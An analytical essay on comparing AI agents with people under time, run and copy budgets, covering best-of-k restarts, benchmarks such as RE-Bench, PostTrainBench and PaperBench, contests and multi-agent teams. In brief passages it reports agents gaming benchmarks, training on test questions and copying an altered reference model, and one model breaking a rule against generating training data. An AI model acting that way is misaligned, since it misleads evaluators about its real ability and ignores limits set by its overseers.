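Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on the RE-Bench scale, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In its best result, the model cut the running time of the fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. An average above 1 is a high standard, since the reference solutions took experts days. But the average uses best-of-k results on most of the tasks, and it doesn't compare the model with people who also get 32 hours. The human attempts date from 2024, when the chatbots people could consult were much weaker.

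Single runs have improved as well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* collects pass-or-fail results on the seven tasks from run logs that METR has released:

| Model | Share of runs that passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These rates can't be compared with the graded scores, because a pass mark reduces each run to a yes or no. Gemini 3 Pro passed about a third of its single runs here, although its average in Google DeepMind's best-of-16 test was above the reference level. Claude Opus 4.6 failed only 3% of its runs, so restarting could barely improve its result on this measure. The choice between one long run and many short ones therefore mattered a great deal for the agents of 2024 on these tasks, but for a model at Claude Opus 4.6's level it matters only if the experimenter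 looks at graded scores or sets harder tasks.

### What one long run can imitate

Joel Becker of METR drew a broader lesson from RE-Bench in the co-written essay *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs...*. Before collecting the data, the researchers expected the agents' scores to level off quickly as the number of runs grew. An early graph seemed to flatten a little between 12 and 20 runs, but with more data the line kept rising.

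That line shows the best score against the number of runs. Becker agrees that a single attempt usually plateaus as it gets more time, but argues that this is easy to get around. A scaffold can stop an attempt after half an hour, save the result, clear the workspace and start again. After eight hours, it can submit the result that scored highest. From the outside, this is one eight-hour run by one copy, and it gets exactly the same score as the best of sixteen half-hour runs.

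When the agent can see its score and reset its workspace, one long run need never do worse than many short ones of the same total length, because the agent can start over periodically and keep its best result. If the long run does worse, the agent or its scaffold has used the time badly, and a few lines of code can fix that. Since the scaffold is part of the agent, the experimenter can credit the agent with the improved score as long as they report the restarts. People can only partly start over, because they can delete their files but still remember what they tried. That memory usually helps them, but it sometimes keeps them attached to a bad idea.

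Many half-hour runs cannot do everything one long run can, because none of them can take a step that depends on more than half an hour of earlier work. A three-hour training job will not finish in any of them, and a bug that appears only after an hour's work will never appear. An agent could leave notes for the next run, and Parikh thought that agents would do better this way, since throwing away everything learned in sixteen attempts is wasteful. But each run would then depend on the one before it, so the runs would have to happen in sequence and would amount to one long run with interruptions.

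Becker's main complaint is that benchmarks seldom let AI systems work long enough to show what they can do. The essay calls an agent's labor "adequate" when the agent can keep spending tokens until its performance stops improving or, for readers who care about cost, until it has cost more than a person would. (METR's expenditure horizon is a measurement based on the second criterion.) One example is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Its author estimates that each would take a person a few hours, which is hundreds of dollars' worth of work, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run. Another example is PaperBench, where people had four times as long as the AI.

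The argument is convincing as a warning about low scores, because an agent that fails on a budget of two dollars might well succeed on two hundred. It is weaker as a forecast of how far scores would rise. RE-Bench's line is straight on an axis where each step doubles the number of runs, so going from 512 runs to 1,024 adds only as much as going from one to two. A reader commenting on the essay expected returns to best-of-k to be logarithmic at best and probably somewhat worse, and the invented scores in the table above follow that pattern. Becker also writes that METR does not yet know the limits of spending more tokens, and that this approach suits some work better, such as large software projects that can be divided or experiments that reward trying many cheap options.

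### Agents that stop early

An agent can also fail to use the hours it has. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one high-end GPU to improve a small language model's score on a particular test, such as a set of programming or mathematics problems, across 28 combinations of four models and seven tests. Agents could write their own training code, find their own data and measure their progress. Before this training, the small models averaged 7.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%. The versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions averaged 51.1%.

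Most agents stopped well before the ten-hour limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex took an average of 53 minutes at medium effort and scored 13.8%. At high effort it took 1 hour 39 minutes and scored 17.8%. The time left after a high-effort run was enough for five more.

Those extra runs might have helped a lot where results varied widely. On a test of whether models can call software functions correctly, GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of 40.8 points across runs, a spread wide enough to make picking the best of several runs very effective. On the competition mathematics test, no agent averaged more than 5% and the spread was only a few points, so restarts would have gained little.

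Rank and colleagues found that within each scaffold, agents that ran longer tended to score higher, and suggested that encouraging agents to use all their time could raise scores. Becker cites this as a sign that the benchmark underrates them. The pattern alone is weak evidence that more time helps, since the agents that ran longer were often different models. But Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents scored roughly 10% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 improved until about five hours and then levelled off, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. The researchers tried 20-hour limits but abandoned them because agents often stopped before the tenth hour. Opus 4.5 would probably have done better if the second five hours had been used for a second run.

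More work per run didn't always help either. Raising GPT-5.1 Codex Max from medium to high effort increased its average time from about four hours to five and a half and nearly doubled its token use, but its score fell from 19.7% to 17.2%. Rank and colleagues suspect that the longer runs exceeded the amount of text the model can process at once, so it had to keep compressing its own history. In one long run, the same model noted a rule against generating training data with OpenAI's models, then broke it about four and a half hours later. The rule had probably dropped out of the text available to the model, and a new run would have included it again.

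In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 was training a small model to write Python programs. Its first training job, on 203,178 examples, needed nearly 15 hours and was cut off after almost six, at 38% complete. With just under four hours left, the agent reduced the training set to 20,000 examples, finished the job, fixed a missing file and scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it trained once more on 30,000 examples and scored 37.3%. A two-hour limit would have meant losing much less time to the first mistake. But the agent avoided repeating that mistake because it was still in the same run, and a fresh copy might have launched the same 15-hour job.

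Keeping the best run also risks selecting one that cheated. In PostTrainBench, an automated judge flagged 12 of Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs for training on the test questions or close copies of them. If flagged runs occurred at random at that rate, a set of four would contain at least one 46% of the time, and a set of sixteen 92% of the time. Cheating tends to produce high scores, so choosing the top score would favour those runs. The benchmark gives flagged runs only the untrained model's score, which removes the advantage when the judge detects the cheating. A similar problem arose in RE-Bench, where one agent asked to speed up the fine-tuning script skipped the training and copied over an altered version of the reference model.

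Agents have improved on PostTrainBench without being given more hours. *TrainExplorer* (2026) used the same ten-hour limit and reported 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 in November, nearly ten points above the best result in March. The developers' own models are still a poor baseline for an equal-time comparison, because teams of specialists used thousands of GPU-hours to train them to be good at many things. Each agent had ten GPU-hours and only one test to improve.

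### How the number of runs moves the crossing point

The crossing point is the time budget at which human scores overtake AI scores, or the reverse. On RE-Bench in 2024, it was between two and eight total hours. It depends on how many runs the AI gets for each hour a person works.

Suppose both scores rise by a fixed amount each time the hours double. The AI score after T hours is A + a·log₂T, and the human score is H + b·log₂T. The AI starts higher (A > H) but people gain more from each doubling (b > a). The curves cross where

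log₂T* = (A − H) / (b − a).

Now let s copies of the agent work side by side against one person, for the same elapsed time. The AI side has s times as many hours, which adds a·log₂s to its score, and the crossing point moves from T* to

T* × s^(a/(b − a)).

Sixteen copies would move a crossing point of five hours to eighty hours if people gain twice as much per doubling as the AI does (an exponent of 1), but only to twenty hours if people gain three times as much (an exponent of ½). As long as the AI's gain per doubling stays constant, enough copies can move the crossing point to any number of hours.

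A small invented example shows what happens when the line does bend. A half-hour AI run scores 0.6 with probability 0.1 and otherwise scores 0. People score 0.10 after two hours, 0.55 after eight and 0.90 after thirty-two. At equal labor-hours, the expected scores are:

| Total labor-hours | Half-hour AI runs | Best AI run | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
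| 32 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The AI scores twice as high as people at two hours, but people are ahead at eight hours and further ahead at thirty-two. If the human score rises by the same amount with each doubling of time between two and eight hours, people overtake the AI just before the fifth hour.

Suppose the experimenter instead holds elapsed time equal at eight hours and runs sixteen streams of AI work side by side. Each stream has time for sixteen half-hour runs, for a total of 256 runs and 128 agent-hours. At least one run is almost certain to succeed, so the AI's expected score is 0.60, above the person's 0.55. The experimenter has changed only which hours have to match, not how good either side is at the task.

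Two streams are enough for this reversal, since the best of 32 runs scores 0.58. In elapsed time, the second stream moves the crossing point from just under five hours to just over nine. Adding more streams, even a thousand, hardly moves it further, because no run scores above 0.6 and a person whose score keeps rising evenly towards 0.90 passes that level shortly before the tenth hour. Moving the crossing point beyond that would require runs that score above 0.6.

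The reversal also depends on running only the AI in parallel. The example so far treats 0.90 as the score of one person who works for 32 hours. METR built its 32-hour figure differently, by taking the best result of four people who worked eight hours each. If 0.90 is that kind of score, four people starting together can reach it in eight elapsed hours, which beats any number of the AI streams.

Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that with 64 total hours on RE-Bench, equivalent to eight streams working for eight hours, the agents of 2024 came close to what people scored in eight hours but were still somewhat behind. Eight parallel streams would also have needed eight times the GPUs of a single stream. Parikh noted that an experimenter has to pay for every run to know which one was best.

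These AI scores all depend on someone being able to tell which run succeeded. If the score were hidden in the invented example, the experimenter would have to submit a half-hour run at random and could expect 0.06. People would then lead at two, eight and thirty-two hours, and adding streams would not raise the AI's expected score.

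## Counting human time, and contests that share only a clock

A person who works on a problem eight hours a day for a week spends 56 hours on it, or 40 in an ordinary five-day week. A single AI copy can run for all 168 hours of the week. If a comparison gives each side "one week", even one copy gets three times as many hours as a person who works every day. If it gives each side 56 hours, the copy uses them up in two days and eight hours, while the person needs the whole week.

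Unattended experiments make human time harder to count. Suppose a researcher works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., then starts a ten-hour training job and returns at 9 the next morning. The researcher has worked for 8 hours, the work and the training job together have taken 18, and 24 hours have passed. An agent working at the same pace would take 18 hours, because its time includes the training job, and it could begin the next step at 3 a.m. Wages depend on the researcher's 8 hours, and a deadline depends on the 24. The fairest human figure to compare with the agent's is probably 18 hours, since it counts the machine's time for both.

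### PaperBench

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) counted human time in this last way in *PaperBench*. In this OpenAI benchmark, an agent or a person tries to reproduce the results of a recent machine-learning paper without using the original code. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the submission meets, from a long list that participants never see.

For the human baseline, eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three independent attempts at each. They worked part-time for up to four weeks, chose their own methods and could use assistants such as ChatGPT. They recorded their hours on timesheets, including any hours their machines spent running experiments overnight, so 48 recorded hours may include far fewer than 48 hours of human attention.

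After the first week, the researchers graded the three attempts at each paper and extended only the best one. This is a form of best-of-k that takes less labor. If each participant had recorded 15 hours by then, a result after 48 hours would have taken 78 labor-hours, including the two abandoned attempts, whereas continuing all three would have taken 144. An early check could eliminate a slow starter who would have won. The choice also depended on grades that the participants could not have worked out for themselves.

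On the three papers with 48 hours of human data, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%. The comparison favours the humans because their figure uses the best of three attempts and o1's is an average. However, taking o1's best of three would have had to raise its score by nearly 15 points to close the gap.

The researchers also let o1 work for 36 hours and graded its progress along the way. It led early, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours of work. Starace and colleagues suggest that people started slowly because they were reading the paper. In calendar time, people would have overtaken o1 later, because a part-time participant had probably recorded fewer than 24 hours when o1's run ended.

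This result is for o1, a model from December 2024, and much of it reflects how badly o1 used its time. In the standard set-up, o1 often stopped early and averaged 13.2% across all 20 papers. With new prompts and no option to stop early, it reached 24.4% within the same 12-hour limit. Extending the limit to 36 hours added only 1.6 points. The new set-up lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%, so which model scored higher depended on the scaffold. By contrast, two newer agents kept improving for hours on PostTrainBench.

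### Four people for eight hours, or one person for thirty-two

METR based RE-Bench's 32-hour score on the best of four people's eight-hour attempts, which isn't the same as letting one person work for 32 hours. Each of the four has to spend time understanding the task, and none of them can finish a chain of steps that takes longer than eight hours. But if the task needs an idea that only some experts have, four people are more likely to include someone who has it.

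Differences between people also affect how fast best-of-k rises. A person's score depends partly on their skill and partly on how a particular attempt happens to go. If σ_b is the standard deviation between people and σ_w the standard deviation between attempts by the same person, and scores are normal, the expected best score among k different people is

μ + κ√(σ_b² + σ_w²),

with μ and κ as before. For copies of one model, σ_b is zero, since they all have the same weights.

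If σ_b = 8 and σ_w = 6, people's scores have a total standard deviation of 10. If the model's runs also vary with a standard deviation of 6, the best of four people scores 10.3 points above the average person, while the best of four copies scores 6.2 points above the average copy. About fifteen copies would be needed to match the four people's gain.

The effect can be larger on tasks marked pass or fail. Suppose half of all specialists know the trick that a task requires and pass it 80% of the time, while the others never pass. A specialist chosen at random has a 40% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of four passes is 87%. Now suppose a model has an even chance of having learned the trick, and also passes 80% of the time if it has. One copy still has a 40% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of four copies passes is only 50%, because either all the copies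 know the trick or none does.

People do not always gain more from best-of-k than AI models do. Runs by the same model can differ enormously, as GPT-5.2's did on one PostTrainBench test, and experts recruited through the same channels may think alike.

Choosing the best person also differs from choosing the best run, because only the part of a score that comes from skill carries over to another attempt. In the example with graded scores, differences between people account for 64% of the variance, so if the best of the four people repeated the task without having learned from the first attempt, they would be expected to keep about 6.6 points of their 10.3-point lead over the average. The best of four copies would be expected to fall back to the average, since it differed from the others only by luck.

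### Contests with a time limit but no limit on copies

Public contests pick the best person from a large pool. If 330 contestants have normally distributed scores, the winner's score is about 2.9 standard deviations above the average. An AI system that beats the winner has therefore beaten an exceptional person, usually on that person's one attempt. But the contest's clock limits only the AI system's elapsed time, and the organisers seldom know how much work the system did in that time.

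| Contest | One human entry | Time limit | Maximum labor-hours per human entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | One student | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | 9 |
| ICPC World Finals | Three students, one computer | 5 hours | 15 |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | One programmer | 10 hours | 10 |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | One programmer | 7 hours | 7 |
| NeuroGrid hacking contest, 2025 | One team | 72 hours | 72 per member |

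OpenAI tested an experimental model on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, according to a statement by its researcher Alexander Wei reproduced in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Three former medallists, who had to agree on each score, gave the model 35 of 42 points for solving five of the six problems, according to Wei's statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Google DeepMind's system also earned 35 points.

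Those conditions match a student's time and tools, but they don't specify how many proofs a system may draft at once. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that models often write several solutions, grade them and keep the strongest. It compares this to several students working separately and submitting only their best answer. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods used, the amount of compute or whether people had been involved. A grader's account, *IMO 2025* (2025), objects to calling any of the AI results "officially graded", because consulting a few individual graders is not the same as going through the official process.

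In 2026, systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese company also known as RedNote, earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote did so first. The rise from 35 points to 42 is worth one problem, and it is weak evidence about the rate of progress. The exam's content and difficulty change so much from year to year that a precise comparison is essentially impossible, according to *IMO 2025*. A perfect score also doesn't show how many drafts a system wrote.

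In the ICPC World Finals, a university contest, teams of three students have five hours to solve twelve programming problems on a single computer, according to TechSpot. The shared computer is an unusual limit on parallel work. Two students can think while the third types, but they can't all write and test programs at once.

OpenAI's system solved all twelve of the 2025 problems within five hours and sent its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as an ensemble of general reasoning models. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest one after nine submissions. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that the system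 could run code but had no internet access. These details cover tools and submissions, but the word "ensemble" leaves the number of copies unclear, and the copies didn't have to share one keyboard as a human team does.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think started ten minutes after the students, had the same five hours and solved ten problems. Google DeepMind (2025) reports a combined time of 677 minutes, which would have put the system second. ICPC scoring adds up the minutes from the start of the contest to each solution, so the system solved its ten problems an average of 68 minutes after the start. The total doesn't measure machine time, because one very fast copy could produce it, and so could ten slower copies working on one problem each.

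**The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI).** This programming contest for school students provides a better measurement of how much repeated attempts add. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ginsburg (2026) tested a small Nemotron model on the 2025 problems. It scored 130 points before specialised training and 291 afterwards. With GenCorrect, a procedure that generates varied solutions, evaluates them and refines them over several rounds, the trained model scored 468, above the gold medal threshold of 438.3. GenCorrect therefore added 177 points, slightly more than the 161 added by training.

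A larger model, in a system built for the competition, then attempted the 2026 problems during the event. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. Ginsburg reports that the system had the same time, internet and submission limits as the contestants. Equal submission limits stop a system from trying hundreds of programs on the official judge, but they don't limit how many programs it can write and test privately before it submits one.

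AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, holds a heuristic final in which each programmer tries to get the highest possible score on one open-ended problem. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), contestants in 2025 had ten hours and could resubmit every five minutes without penalty. That allows about 120 submissions. An OpenAI model worked for the full ten hours without human help and came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. OpenAI did not reveal which model it was, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

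The 2026 heuristic final lasted two days, and OpenAI's system won easily. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed how hard this is to estimate. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) prevented submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. People need much of that time for sleep, but software can keep working and submit the result in the morning. The same page sets no limit on the number of AI copies. The rules do protect against lucky scores, because AtCoder ranked only each entrant's last valid submission, using test inputs not used in the provisional ranking.

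A separate algorithm final asked for exact solutions to five problems in seven hours. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best of the twelve human finalists. According to The Decoder, Borys Minaiev of OpenAI told viewers that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with "a small harness to scale compute at test time" and no internet access. The system could therefore use extra compute during the contest, but the remark doesn't include how much it used or how many copies ran. Time also mattered, since the system still hadn't solved two of the problems after two hours and several attempts, and it needed about three hours to solve the first of those two.

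The fullest disclosure comes from a smaller AtCoder event, a four-hour heuristic contest in December 2025. Sakana AI entered its ALE-Agent, which finished ahead of all 804 human participants. The agent generated many programs in parallel, selected the best and used what it had learned to write more. It made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 calls a minute, at a total cost of about $1,300. Each human contestant had the same four hours. The win was the best of several results, since ALE-Agent had entered a series of contests without winning, and its overall rating would have placed it 66th among active users.

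AtCoder does not let human contestants work this way. Its June 2025 rules let people ask AI for ideas or code but ban scripts that generate many candidates and choose among them by score (AtCoder, 2025). AtCoder says such methods are extremely effective in short contests and could make them "pay-to-win". Sakana AI's agent competed by special permission. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) would ban generative AI, except for code completion, in short heuristic contests and possibly create separate divisions for people with and without AI in long ones.

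Hack The Box, a cybersecurity company, runs contests in which teams break into prepared systems to find hidden codes called flags. In an April 2025 event, five of eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The best AI team still finished just outside the top 20 of 403 human teams, according to CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*.

The larger NeuroGrid contest that November had 36 challenges and lasted 72 hours. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, published in March 2026, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human direction with 958 human-only teams. Among teams that solved anything, the AI-augmented teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%. The report's headline ratio for all active teams, 3.2, is an average of the ratios for each challenge, so challenges that very few people solved can have a large effect on it.

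Among the top 5% of teams, those with AI solved challenges about four times as fast, but the best human-only team solved all 36 while the best AI-augmented team solved 32. Neither result shows which group was more capable. There were 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-augmented teams. If the two groups were equally good and scores were normally distributed, the best of the 958 would be expected to score about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the best of the 120. Hack The Box does not report how many agents or people each team had, so the fourfold speed advantage could come from one fast agent or from several working on different challenges at once.

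By 2026 the two kinds of team had begun to merge. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counted 93 agent accounts across 54 teams in that year's main business contest, and 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one. The company warns that this does not prove the agents caused the high rankings, and the strongest teams may have been the first to adopt them. The median solve came 827 minutes after the start, compared with 1,564 in 2024, but the challenges, the teams and their tools had all changed. Several agents can also submit their work through one account, so the number of agent accounts doesn't show how many copies took part.

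### Tao's objection, and a user's reply

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles and a former International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, raised the general problem on Mastodon in July 2025. In his example, Olympiad students could get days instead of hours, receive rewritten questions, use the internet, work as a team, or have their team leader offer hints and submit only the best solution. The students would still have written every proof, but some who could not win bronze under the usual rules might win gold. Tao concluded that results obtained under different conditions are hard to compare, and declined to comment on self-reported AI results unless the method had been public before the contest.

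Tao's argument allows comparisons between AI and humans, provided that the experimenter fixes and states the conditions, although one reader in the discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* took it to mean that "you can't compare AI to humans". The argument applies to some contests more than others. OpenAI's stated conditions for the 2025 IMO ruled out extra time and outside tools, but didn't specify how many copies worked on each problem or how the submitted proof was chosen. If the system chose the proof, that choice was part of its ability, much like a scaffold that restarts an agent and keeps its best result, but if a person chose it, the result is partly that person's.

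A good reason to report elapsed-time results is that a user with a deadline wants a correct answer in time, and need not care whether one copy or a thousand produced it. Similarly, a customer who hires an engineering firm doesn't usually ask how many engineers worked on the job. The AtCoder victories are impressive when judged by elapsed time.

The reply works only if the user can get the same arrangement outside the contest, including the compute and a way to recognise the right answer. At the ICPC finals, an official judge could reject eight wrong programs without harm and accept the ninth. A company choosing one repair for a live payment system has no such judge, and a wrong repair can do damage before anyone tries another.

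## Copies that divide the work among themselves

The formulas for best-of-k assume that no copy sees another's work. Sixteen independent runs produce sixteen complete attempts, and the experimenter discards fifteen. In an agent team, the copies divide one task or share what they find, and deliver a single result. A team can therefore finish sooner than any one copy could, and one copy's discovery can save the others a long search. But the copies spend some time dividing the work, reading each other's messages and fitting the pieces together.

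### One team run from start to finish

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 copies of an early version of that model wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A formal proof is written in a programming language, here Lean, so that a computer can check every step.

Anthropic's researchers gave the team 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones toward it), a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results that an earlier project had proved. They made one copy the lead, whose job was to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999 copies, the helpers. A helper claimed a task in a shared database, wrote a proof on its own branch (a separate version of the project's files) and checked it with Lean. It then asked to merge the branch into the main version, where a grader checked the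 proof. If two branches in a project like this change the same lines, they conflict, and an agent has to reconcile them before the work counts. Agents also used the database to share notes and record finished work so that others could build on it.

The run took 28.7 hours. The earlier project took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days, about nine times as long. That ratio doesn't measure the value of a larger team, because the larger team also had a different model and a head start of 47 results. The comparison also depends on the unit. A thousand copies working for 28.7 hours is 28,700 agent-hours, more than the 26,400 that a hundred copies could have worked in 11 days. But the larger team generated about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the earlier project.

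That is 2 million tokens per copy, which would take about eight hours to generate at the 69 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis lists for Claude Fable 5.1. The average copy therefore probably wasn't generating tokens for most of the run. It may have been running Lean, waiting for a result it needed, or idle.

### Where teams lose time

Some of the loss comes from hardware limits. When the researchers put 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Agents can also lose track of the project, which is why the first attempts in the earlier Fermat project failed. The agents recovered only after moving to a platform that could list which unproved pieces were ready to work on.

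Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on how well agents merge their work. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, with a shared forum and a shared code repository. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests to merge code and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the share of requests merged fell steeply as the team grew.

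Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its code. Every model's games were bad, so a high merge rate does not guarantee a good product. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch with the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for limited capacity flooded the job queue, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Experimenters can reduce this duplication by giving copies different starting directions.

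### The longest chain of dependent steps

Even a team that wasted no time would face a limit on speed. Suppose a task has ten parts that take an hour each. Four of them form a chain, in which each part needs the result of the one before, and the other six can be done at any time. The task takes at least four hours however many copies work on it, because the fourth part of the chain cannot start until three hours have passed.

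| Copies | Elapsed hours | Agent-hours worked | Agent-hours idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 10 | 3,990 |

In general, if the task contains W hours of work, its longest chain takes L hours and N copies work on it, then

elapsed time ≥ max(L, W/N).

Here W/N falls below L at three copies, and any further copies only wait. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in terms of the share of work that cannot run in parallel.

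The table assumes that the lead starts the chain immediately. If three copies did the six free parts first, those would take two hours and the chain another four, for a total of six hours. A lead that cannot tell which parts depend on which can easily make this mistake.

Coordination adds steps that must happen in order. If the lead needs half an hour to divide the task and another half hour to combine the results, three copies take five hours instead of four. In a large project, merging can become the longest chain of such steps. If one agent merges every part and each merge takes six minutes, merging ten parts takes an hour and merging a thousand takes 100 hours, however quickly the helpers finish.

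A person who also needs an hour per part would take ten hours. The team of three finishes in two-fifths of the elapsed time but works the same total number of hours. Three people who divided the task the same way would also finish in four hours, so the advantage comes from the number of workers. Neither a person nor a thousand copies would finish within three elapsed hours, unless the copies did each part in less than an hour.

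### Teams against single agents

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares teams with single agents at building 50 web applications, each from a written specification. In a team, a lead agent could use up to five subagents at once. Each application's score is the share of automated interface tests it passes. The two models ran at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

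| Model and effort | Arrangement | Score | Mean cost per app | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Single | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Single | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Single | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 |
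| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Single | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only the 7.3-point gain for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for four comparisons. Most of the extra money paid for processing the same text repeatedly. Each subagent keeps its own copy of the specification and its working notes, and the software sends both to the model again with every call.

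The Opus teams were slower than the single agents because their lead lengthened the series of steps that had to happen one after another. It usually wrote a plan for how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Sol's lead, by contrast, handed out parts within the first few minutes.

This test doesn't hold cost equal, so it can't show whether a team is the best use of the money. For the price of one medium-effort Sol team, an experimenter could buy two and a half single runs and keep the best, but Vals AI ran each arrangement only once. Paying for more effort from a single agent raised Sol's score more than using a team did, but it cost more and took three times as long. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyses the same choice mathematically, as a fixed budget that can pay for one stronger agent or for many agents. The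 choice of model mattered at least as much here, since a single medium-effort Opus agent scored about the same as the maximum-effort Sol team for less than half the money.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to give teams and single agents equal budgets. A single agent could take as many reasoning steps as a whole team. The study, from Google and MIT, covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with up to four agents. It used four kinds of team: agents that worked separately before a program joined their answers, agents under a lead, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of the last two.

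| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change was −0.3%, but results depended so heavily on the task that the average is little help in choosing an arrangement. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The lead agent then combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could make an object by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team used separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft,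 though only the crafting agent was needed.

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Vals AI's result for medium-effort Sol doesn't fit this estimate, because a team helped even though the single agent already scored 77.6%, but the team had a larger budget. The models in Google's study are also old (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the newest), and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination.

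The separate agents in this study also differ from best-of-k, because the program that joined their answers didn't compare them or choose the best. Their poor results are therefore not evidence against running several attempts and keeping the best.

The budgets were only roughly equal. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that single agents in Google's study took 7.2 turns on average, while teams with a lead took 27.7. Its own test caps the total tokens that a system's agents generate, including hidden reasoning and messages to each other. If the Google teams generated more text than the single agents, their gains in financial analysis are less impressive than they look, and their losses in Minecraft are worse.

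*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can sometimes replace a team, performing nearly as well with far fewer tokens and less delay. This is plausible wherever the team's specialists would have worked one after another anyway.

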